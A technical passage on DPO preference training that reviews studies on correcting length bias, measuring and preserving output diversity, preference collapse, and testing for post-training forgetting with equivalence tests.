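On both of Park and colleagues' datasets, R-DPO brought answer lengths much closer to the SFT model's. Their main reported gain, an increase in win rate of up to 20 per cent, should be interpreted cautiously because it compares R-DPO at a small β with plain DPO at β = 0.5. They compared these models because their answers had similar lengths, but the plain DPO models had also moved less far from the reference model. At equal β, R-DPO did slightly better than DPO on Anthropic-HH and slightly worse on TL;DR, and neither difference was statistically significant. It is safer to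 conclude that R-DPO shortened answers with little or no loss of quality, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers.

In a longer run on Anthropic-HH, the R-DPO model kept improving for two epochs, while plain DPO peaked early. The final R-DPO model had the higher win rate, with answers almost half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence. On the Reddit summaries, however, R-DPO still over-optimised with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so DPO can evidently exploit features other than length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that R-DPO may even have made the over-optimisation worse.

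Liu, Bai and colleagues report that LD-DPO shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent compared with DPO and improved benchmark results. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Lu and colleagues report that SamPO also shortened answers and improved on DPO by 5 to 12 per cent.

#### A test with real annotators

SamPO did much worse in the September 2026 experiment by Ferrara and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B in full and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 30,847 judgements from 227 MultiPref annotators. The table gives the average answer length on 300 held-out prompts across three runs per method.

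| Method | 0.5B, tokens | Growth removed | 8B, tokens | Growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 378 | 0% |
| BA-DPO, one θ for everyone | 341 | 45% | 344 | 50% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77% | 317 | 89% |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 383 | −7% |

DPO added 96 tokens to the 0.5B model's answers and 68 to the 8B model's. SamPO's answers were even longer, clearly so at 0.5B, but the difference at 8B was within the margin of error. These annotators strongly favoured long responses, so a method that corrects only the sum over tokens was unlikely to remove most of the growth.

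That doesn't explain why SamPO made answers longer than DPO did, but the end-of-sequence marker may be part of the reason. SamPO keeps every token of the shorter response, but when the other response is twice as long, it samples that response's marker only half the time. If the longer response is preferred, training still discourages stopping early at full strength but encourages stopping later at only half strength. LD-DPO also reduces the weight of the longer response's marker, yet it shortened answers in its own tests, so this can't be the full explanation.

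R-DPO reduced length the most, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that it reversed the length bias. They compared how accurately the implicit reward predicted held-out votes on pairs of responses that differed greatly in length and on pairs that didn't. Under DPO, the reward was more accurate on the pairs that differed greatly, by 13 percentage points at 0.5B and 9 at 8B. Under R-DPO, it was 4 points less accurate on those pairs at both sizes, and under BA-DPO the difference was close to zero. However, an unbiased reward should also do somewhat worse on pairs where length swayed the votes, so R-DPO's 4-point gap is weak evidence of reversal. R-DPO's answers were also still slightly longer than the reference model's.

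The danger of too strong a penalty is better established. With α = 0.02, R-DPO cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens on average, less than half the reference length. The share of answers with Markdown rose to 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent under DPO. The model had apparently replaced length with formatting, which annotators also liked, so a developer who penalises length should monitor formatting too.

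#### Mixed results for averaging

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, tested length normalisation within AttentionPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the tokens a model attends to when it judges the two answers. Switching from a length-scaled sum to an average had these effects on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Length-scaled sum | Average |
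|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| MT-Bench, score | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1 | 44.6 |

Huang, Li and colleagues also raised β from 0.005 to 2.0, which kept the overall strength roughly constant, because with responses of about 360 tokens a β of 0.005 on the sum is equivalent to 1.8 on the average. They suspect that averaging hurt because it rewards quality per token instead of the total quality of the answer. Shorter answers could also explain part of the drop, since the length-controlled win rate, the only metric that corrects for length, rose slightly. The fall on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard is still large enough to make averaging a risky default.

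In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless chose length-normalised DPO for a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, to keep the training signal from favouring longer or shorter responses. They set β to 5, which for a 5,000-token solution is equivalent to a β of 0.001 on summed log-probabilities. They trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each.

After DPO, accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points on all seven benchmarks with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but with a limit of 64,000 it rose on three and fell on four. Using the larger limit improved scores by at most 2.5 points before DPO and by 6 to 14 points afterwards. The most likely explanation is that solutions became much longer and more of them reached the token limit before finishing, although the evaluation runs at the two limits also differed in how many requests they processed at once. If that explanation is right, averaging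 over tokens did not prevent growth in length.

The extra length seems to have been useful here, since the model solved more problems when it had room to finish. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that length regularisation in DPO shortened the Ling models' outputs without improving overall performance, and warns that it may penalise the long answers that complex tasks need. Comparing length and accuracy separately on easy and hard prompts shows whether a correction is removing padding or necessary work.

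## Measuring and preserving diversity of outputs

Diversity can't be measured from a single answer, so developers sample several answers to each prompt, score how much they differ, and average the scores over prompts. They must keep the sampling temperature fixed, because values above 1 flatten the model's token probabilities and values below 1 sharpen them. The choice of score also matters, because a model's wording can become more varied while its ideas become less varied.

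### What the scores measure

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, scored sets of 16 answers in several ways. For wording they used expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), where an n-gram is a run of n tokens. If the answers contain T n-grams, of which U are different, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

EAD = U / (V[1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]).

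The denominator, the number of different n-grams that T random draws would produce, is meant to correct for length. The correction is small in practice. With V = 100,000 and T = 3,200, the denominator is about 3,149, so EAD nearly equals the share of n-grams that are different. EAD rises when a model rewords the same idea and falls when one answer repeats itself, even if the 16 answers have nothing in common.

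Embedding distance measures variety of meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity between two vectors, averaged over all pairs. The score can be low for answers that take opposite sides on the same topic and high for nonsense.

The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K matrix of cosines divided by K. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated. Eight copies of one answer and eight of an unrelated one score 2. Sixteen answers that are all 0.12 apart score about 1.9. Because both measures use the same embeddings, a fall in the Vendi score does not independently confirm a fall in embedding distance.

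To detect disagreement between answers, Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their score is 1 plus the probability of contradiction minus the probability of implication. Unrelated answers score about 1, and contradictory ones score higher. A high score can mean that the model expresses several opinions, or only that it is incoherent. The method matches sentences by position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated.

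When answers can be checked, pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems, while another has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but with 16 samples the first still solves half the problems and the second solves nearly all. Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so it is a fair way to compare diversity only when the models have similar pass@1.

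None of these scores shows how much diversity is right. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using a collision ratio, which is the probability that two of a model's answers match, divided by the same probability for two people's answers. On three large social surveys, three of the four small chat models tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, which means too little variety. On programming problems, where the ratio used similarity instead of exact matches, it ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

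A weak model's variety may also consist largely of mistakes. If 16 attempts at one sum produce nine different wrong totals, training that removes the errors will lower the diversity scores, but that variety is not worth preserving. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculate embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released checkpoints from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested opinions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and used 500 prompts for most tasks.

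All the checkpoints descend from one base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT data came from just two teacher models. Models in the Instruct line answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks:

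| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues say DPO had a small effect in the Think line because SFT had left little diversity to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed only about 11 per cent of the diversity that Think still had after SFT, compared with about 37 per cent for Instruct.

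The average for Instruct also covers a wide range of results across tasks. DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's diversity on a task of predicting code output, and 53 per cent on news summaries. It removed only 9 per cent on stories, after SFT had removed 49 per cent. On GSM8K, diversity rose by 21 per cent of the base level at the DPO stage.

Over all of training, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Lexical variety mostly held steady or rose, though it fell on four of the six mathematics and code tasks. On stories, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In the Instruct line, DPO alone raised EAD on 12 of the 15 tasks and lowered embedding distance on 14, so a developer who logged only distinct n-grams would have concluded that DPO made the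 model more varied.

#### How much of the loss was errors

On IFEval, 83 per cent of the fall in embedding distance remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, so most of the fall was a real loss of diversity. The share was 57 to 64 per cent on three mathematics sets and under 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For MBPP, another programming set, they report 38 per cent, but their averages imply about 62. From the base model to the final Instruct model, the average distance fell from 0.291 to 0.069 among all programs and from 0.196 to 0.058 among correct ones. All these shares are rough, because a prompt counts only if it has at least two correct answers, and fewer prompts meet that condition for the base model, probably the easier ones.

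The narrowing during DPO did little harm to Instruct's pass@16, which rose from 95.4 to 96.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 96.3 to 97.0 on HumanEval, and fell from 83.2 to 81.6 on algebra. Geometry was the clearest exception, falling from 61.0 to 54.9.

Variety among correct answers can still be useful. On algebra, one of the RL-Zero models solved about 49 per cent of problems at the first attempt, as did the final Think model with its written reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied as the Think model's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7.

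Karouzos and colleagues conclude that switching off the reasoning does not restore diversity, yet in their figures it roughly doubled the final Think model's embedding distance on all three summarisation sets. Much of the added variety was probably bad summaries, since on one set the model's win rate against reference summaries fell from 97.8 to 49.6 per cent.

#### Confounds and conflicting studies

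Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the training data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so the 38 per cent loss after Instruct's SFT is what remained after a 62 per cent fall and a partial recovery. The two lines also used different DPO pairs, and every result comes from one model family at one size. The check on answer length compares tasks, averaging over all the models, so it can't rule out that length contributed to the differences between checkpoints. The study also didn't measure log-ratios, so it can't show whether suppression of rejected responses caused any of the narrowing.

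The base model is also a doubtful standard, because some of its variety is poor text. Its summaries of Reddit posts won only 26 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries. The RL-Zero models, which kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, solved only 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

Other studies cited by Karouzos and colleagues place the largest loss at different stages. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, while Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. The difference in tasks doesn't explain the disagreement, because SFT reduced the variety of Instruct's stories far more than DPO did. A more likely explanation is that the models were in different states when DPO began. Developers should therefore measure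 diversity after both SFT and DPO, or they may blame DPO for an earlier loss.

### Preference collapse

Some loss of diversity comes from DPO's own objective, because its optimum divides reward differences by β. If a fraction p of people prefer one answer to another, this gives

odds after training = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

With equal reference odds and β = 0.1, a 60:40 preference becomes 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. Other cases are as follows:

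| β | 55:45 preference | 60:40 preference | 80:20 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 58 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | about 3,300 to 1 | about 1 trillion to 1 |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case of this bias preference collapse, in which the model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They note that it happens even with a perfect reward model, so collecting more labels won't fix it. They also argue that stopping training early can't completely remove the bias, because the training objective's optimum is itself biased.

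Whether this is harmful depends on why people disagreed. If the 40 per cent were careless, sharpening works like a majority vote and removes noise. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, accept that this may often be the case. Labellers disagreed 37 per cent of the time in Anthropic-HH, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. But if the 40 per cent held a different political view or liked a different kind of story, sharpening makes the model less likely to produce outputs that they wanted.

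### Telling collapse from over-suppression

Suppressing rejected responses too strongly could also narrow the outputs. Under the squeezing effect, the probability they lose moves to answers the model already favoured, regardless of what labellers thought of those answers. A smaller β should make both problems worse, so varying β can't separate them.

A better test uses preferences that depend on one property of an answer and measures diversity in another. At the objective's optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If labels depend only on whether an answer has valid formatting, then validly formatted answers should keep their relative odds, and any narrowing among them must have another cause. If the answers that gained probability were the ones the reference model already favoured, that would point to squeezing.

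Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, ran a similar test while looking for a remedy. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. More than 10 per cent of the invented people were called Astrid. Their DPO baseline used correctly formatted outputs as preferred responses and badly formatted ones as rejected. These labels did not favour any name, yet DPO made the invented people less varied. Diversity fell further in online training, where the current model generated the pairs at each step.

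That result could come from over-suppression or from chance, but not from preference collapse. If a name happens to appear often among the preferred samples, training makes it more likely, and online training then samples it even more often. The experiment also trained on a single prompt, which may have exaggerated the effect. Ren's experiment with random token sequences is further evidence that rejected examples can sharpen a model when there is no preference to learn. Neither result shows how much each cause contributes in ordinary DPO.

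When β is large enough, developers could estimate how much of the lost diversity is due to the DPO objective. They would sample many answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score from a trusted reward function, and calculate the diversity of the weighted set. This estimates how diverse the answers would be if the model optimised the objective exactly. If the DPO model's answers are less diverse than that, the difference has another cause. When β is small, a few answers would carry nearly all the weight and the estimate would be useless.

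### Why raising the temperature recovers only part of the loss

Raising the sampling temperature requires no extra training, so it is the obvious first thing to try. At temperature t, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning odds of 1.5^10 back into 1.5 would require a temperature of 10.

Much lower temperatures already do damage. Suppose two good tokens, A and B, have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.017, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.003:

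| Temperature | Odds of A over B | Chance of an unsuitable token | Chance of none in 100 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 to 1 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 29 to 1 | 3.5% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 15 to 1 | 30% | practically zero |

At a temperature of 1.5, B is still rare, but the text is incoherent. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in general terms in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. In most contexts, grammar and sense rule out nearly every token, but a softmax still gives each of those tokens some probability, and a higher temperature increases their combined probability. In a simplified model, they show that the share of all good text that a model can produce typically rises slightly with temperature, then falls. They recommend training for coverage and lowering the temperature when quality matters more.

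Cutting off the least likely tokens helps. Min-p sampling, for instance, discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is a tenth and the cut-off is applied after the temperature, the sampler discards all the unsuitable tokens in the example at a temperature of 1.8 and barely keeps B. At 1.5 it discards B as well. Suitable and unsuitable tokens are harder to separate in real text, because a rare word may be what a good story needs, and its probability doesn't distinguish it from a mistake.

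Temperature also acts on one token at a time. Answers differ in plot, argument or method, and a few early tokens may determine which of these the model produces. A temperature high enough to change those choices also makes the hundreds of tokens that follow more random.

### Forward KL and other divergences

An answer that the trained model has almost stopped writing adds almost nothing to the usual KL penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, so dropping one of its common answers is expensive. To use it in DPO, set f(t) = −log t in the general f-DPO loss, where t is the ratio of a response's probabilities under the trained and reference models. The margin becomes

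m = β(1/t_l − 1/t_w).

In the two-answer example with equal reference odds and β = 0.1, the best model under forward KL turns a 60:40 preference into odds of about 8 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 under DPO. An 80:20 preference becomes about 28 to 1 instead of a million to 1. Forward KL still overrepresents the majority answer, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

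Forward KL also limits over-suppression. If the preferred response keeps its probability, the rejected one has to lose only 3.9 nats to reach a margin of 5, compared with 50 under DPO. However, raising the preferred response's probability can add at most β to the margin, so nearly all of a large margin still has to come from lowering the probability of the rejected one.

At the same β, the model also learns less from the labels with forward KL, so a fair comparison would tune β for each loss. Slocum and colleagues tried a series of divergences from the usual KL to forward KL, and stopped there because anything further along the series produced incoherent text. Forward KL doesn't guarantee diversity either, because its optimum also concentrates on the answers with the highest reward as β shrinks. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showing that common reward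 structures can lead to concentrated optima under either direction of KL.

### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

The usual KL penalty is the cross-entropy minus the trained model's entropy, and β scales both. The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers, which is high when the reference model assigns those answers low probability. The entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the same answers, which is high when the trained model spreads probability widely.

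Soft preference learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( α[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − β[log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)] ).

When α = β, SPL is ordinary DPO. The best model under SPL is the best DPO model with the probability of each whole answer raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β works like a temperature for complete answers, but unlike ordinary temperature it never changes which answers are more likely. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, a 60:40 preference multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by 7.6. With α = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5. Xiao and colleagues' remedy, which they tested with reinforcement learning, rewards entropy in the same way and is designed to match people's preferences exactly.

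A larger α also reduces the gap in log-probabilities needed for a given margin, so it should limit suppression too. If SPL restores diversity, that doesn't show which of the two causes had reduced it.

Before training, DPO's margin is zero for every pair, whereas SPL's is (α − β) times the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a pair whose preferred response is 20 nats less probable than the rejected one starts with a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. If the preferred response is 20 nats more probable, the weight is 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose preferred response was the less probable one. Longer answers usually have lower total log-probabilities, so SPL may also give more weight to pairs with a long preferred response, and developers who use it should watch for growth in length.

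Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic-HH with SPL and with DPO, then plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried, including min-p. At high values of α/β, the quality of SPL's answers declined, but they never became mostly nonsense.

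They also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and tested it on mathematics problems, with these success rates in per cent:

| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |

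SPL helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, where many of DPO's samples repeated earlier solutions. It was a poor choice for anyone who wants one good answer, since accuracy on easy problems fell by about ten points. The best α/β also differed between the two datasets, and the hard problems came from samples of only 200 problems per dataset. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems. A developer who already uses min-p may therefore gain little from retraining with SPL.

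### Choosing pairs for rarity

DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are chosen. For each prompt, it samples a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model. A setting ρ defines one group of answers near the top of the range of scores and another near the bottom. The preferred response is the most unusual answer in the top group, and the rejected response is the least unusual answer in the bottom group. With ρ = 0, the method chooses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, as DPO often does. Researchers can define "unusual" as improbable under the model, as containing rare words, or by using a judge model to select answers.

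DivPO lowers the probability of answers the model was likely to write, which should cause less squeezing than lowering the probability of unlikely ones. It may therefore counter over-suppression as well as preference collapse, although Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this.

In the persona task, online DivPO increased diversity by up to 30 per cent over the original model and up to 46 per cent over online DPO, with better quality than online DPO. It also spread probability more evenly over the common names rather than only adding rare ones. In another task, where the model had to suggest five keywords for a story, the researchers report a 75 per cent increase in diversity with win rates similar to those of standard methods. Five keywords are much easier to vary than a finished story, so the gain may not carry over to long texts.

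The method needs a large pool of answers, 100 per prompt in the keyword task, and a reward model to score them. It also skips the highest-scoring answer when a rarer one is good enough. If ρ is too large, the top group will include weak answers that are merely unusual. In the persona task, where every valid answer had the same reward, the researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to maintain quality.

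### Weighting unusual or minority preferences

For creative writing, developers can keep their existing pairs and give more weight in the loss to those with an unusual preferred response. Small increases in weight can have large effects. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer a conventional ending and 40 an unusual one, β = 0.1, and the reference model gives both endings equal probability. If each win for the unusual ending counts 1.2 times, the totals are 60 and 48, and the optimal model's odds of choosing the conventional ending over the unusual one fall from 58:1 to about 9:1. At a weight of 1.5 the two endings are equally likely, and above that the model prefers the unusual one. Developers therefore need to choose the weights as carefully as β, and someone has to check that the unusual responses given more weight are good.

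If the disagreement is between groups of people, it may be better to model the groups. Liu and colleagues describe several variants of DPO that do this. EM-DPO infers different types of preference from the data and learns a response strategy for each. GDPO first predicts how beliefs are distributed and then writes responses that fit a given belief. These methods preserve differences between groups, but they don't necessarily make answers more varied within a group.

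## Testing for forgetting, and limiting how the weights can move

DPO can damage a skill without any sign of it in the training statistics, because the loss depends only on the responses in the preference data. Developers can find such damage only by testing the model on other tasks before and after training. In one unusually careful test, the same training runs left one skill intact and badly damaged another.

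### Tasks and baselines

The right baseline is the model immediately before DPO. A comparison with an earlier checkpoint also counts the effects of SFT, which are often larger. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and tracked 52 measures of general ability and behaviour. Under matched training conditions, these measures got worse by an average of 2.71 per cent after DPO and 12.66 per cent after SFT. When DPO followed SFT, it recovered some of what SFT had lost. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, about nine tenths of the drop on six general benchmarks came from continued pretraining and about one tenth from the preference stage. However, half of their preference data was general, which may have helped to preserve other skills.

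Testing for forgetting takes more than factual questions. In the CapTrack experiments, DPO left factual knowledge largely intact, but performance in other languages fell by around 9 per cent in some models. Some of the CapTrack measures describe a model's habits, and a change in a habit isn't always a loss. DPO made these models' answers slightly shorter, which counts as forgetting in this framework, but many developers would welcome it.

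An average can also hide losses that gains elsewhere cancel out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and separately those that changed the other way. In multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses cause some of these changes. If a is the accuracy before training, b the accuracy afterwards and k the number of options, the share of questions that luck should change in each direction is

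(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right before DPO and 780 afterwards. The net loss of 20 could come from losing 70 correct answers and gaining 50. Guessing would account for about 15 changes in each direction, leaving about 55 questions forgotten and 35 learned. This estimate assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options and independently each time. It doesn't cover other randomness in sampled answers, so it is worth running the pre-DPO model twice to see how many answers change without DPO.

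### Separating format slips from wrong content

A strict answer checker can make accuracy appear to collapse when it hasn't. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, asked a model to extract the stock ticker, section and date from company filings. Partway through one DPO run, accuracy appeared to have dropped to 55 per cent. But in 69 of the 72 rejected answers, the only error was that the model had written "1" or "7A" instead of "Item 1" or "Item 7A". With those answers counted as correct, accuracy was 98.1 per cent.

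To avoid this mistake, Yuan sorted answers into four groups: exact matches, correct answers in a different form, answers with the wrong content, and output that broke the required format. Developers need all four counts because software that expects "Item 1" may still fail when it receives "1". They also need to settle the scoring rules before the main test, or they could keep loosening them until the measured drop in performance disappears. Yuan wrote the rule about section numbers after a pilot run and froze it before the main runs.

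Even an answer with the wrong content doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that answered an ordinary factual question and then carried on into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. If worked examples also restore a DPO model's correct answers, the model still has the knowledge but no longer uses it readily.

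### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often take a result of "no significant difference" to mean that a skill survived. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that this is weak evidence, because a small test can miss a real change. An equivalence test instead requires the tester to first choose a tolerance δ, the largest change that would not matter in practice, and then show that the true change is smaller.

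The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the change is above −δ and the other whether it is below +δ, each at the 5 per cent level. The model passes both if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies between −δ and +δ. With a tolerance of 5 points, the possible outcomes are as follows:

| 90% interval for the change, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±5? |
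|---|---|---|
| −9 to +5 | No | Not shown |
| −1.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| −3.5 to −1 | Yes | Yes |
| −12 to −6 | Yes | No |

In the first row, a conventional test would not detect a problem, although the model may have lost 9 points. The third row means that the change is real but small. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's tolerance of 10.

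The tolerance needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. A smaller tolerance requires a much larger test. Suppose DPO changes 10 per cent of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The tester then needs about 340 questions for an 80 per cent chance of passing at a tolerance of 5 points, and about 2,100 at 2 points. If only a decline matters, testing the lower limit is enough.

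### One skill kept, one lost

Yuan applied these methods to Qwen3.5-4B. Eight DPO runs started from the same SFT model with different random seeds, and each made 180 updates on 549 preference pairs. The loss averaged log-ratios over tokens, used β = 0.5, and included an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. In 378 of the pairs, the preferred response was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected response was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the rejected response called the wrong tool.

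The tests had 160 questions for each of three skills: the extraction task, writing a tool call in JSON (a structured data format), and routing, in which the model had to reply with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Yuan chose the tolerance of 5 points by judgement before the main runs.

| Skill | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over questions | Runs within ±5 |
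|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | 0 of 8 |

A skill passed only if both intervals and at least seven of the eight runs stayed within the tolerance. Extraction passed easily. JSON calls narrowly failed because the interval over questions extended just beyond −5. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 answers lost across the eight runs, so a different set of questions could have given a noticeably different result, and running more seeds would not have removed that uncertainty.

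Routing failed on every criterion. Its loss ranged from 17 to 45 points across runs, so anyone who trained only one model could have badly misjudged the damage.

Testing only the final model would also have missed some of the damage. Average accuracy on JSON calls was 89.1 per cent at the checkpoint where the margin first reached 3, and it later recovered to 95.2. For routing, Yuan separated invalid labels from valid but wrong ones. The table gives the averages over eight runs, with the log-ratio of the rejected responses in nats per token:

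| Margin | Correct | Invalid label | Wrong label | Rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% | – |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% | −2.1 |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% | −6.0 |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% | −10.2 |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −14.2 |

At a margin of about 3, nearly half of the errors were labels the model invented, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Further training removed a little under half of these invented labels, but the number of wrong labels kept rising.

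#### Whether suppression did the damage

More than 96 per cent of the margin came from suppressing rejected responses, while the preferred ones stayed close to their original probability. Some of the results count against the idea that suppression ruined routing, and Yuan doesn't claim that it did. Between the third checkpoint and the last, the rejected responses lost a further 8 nats per token, yet routing improved by 5 points. The run with the largest routing loss had suppressed rejected responses by 12.6 nats per token, which was less than average, while the run with the smallest loss had suppressed them by 15.3. However, wrong labels became steadily more common as suppression increased.

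The SFT term is another possible cause. At the first step, it pushes up the preferred responses with twice the weight that DPO does. By a margin of 3, DPO's push has weakened so much that the SFT term's is about 21 times as strong. Most of the preferred responses are long analyses, so imitating them could by itself make a model worse at replying with a single label. The larger losses from SFT in the CapTrack comparison make this more plausible. Yuan had no control without the SFT term. A run with only the SFT term would be equally useful.

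Yuan suggests that routing suffered because its terse labels are the least like the long preferred responses. Absence from the preference data can't explain this, because extraction was also absent and survived. But the SFT data contained 130 routing examples and none in the extraction format, so routing may have been a more recently learned and more fragile behaviour. Three tasks are too few to decide between these explanations.

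Changes in log-probability were a poor substitute for checking what the model wrote. Correct JSON calls lost 1.04 nats per token and correct routing labels lost 1.47, but the two tasks' losses in accuracy differed much more. The measured margin also depended on the model's numerical precision. With the 4-bit weights used in training, the final margin on the training pairs averaged 7.1. When Yuan loaded the same adapters onto the uncompressed model, it was only 3.0. Developers should therefore compare margins only at the same precision, and test skills on the model in the form they will deploy.

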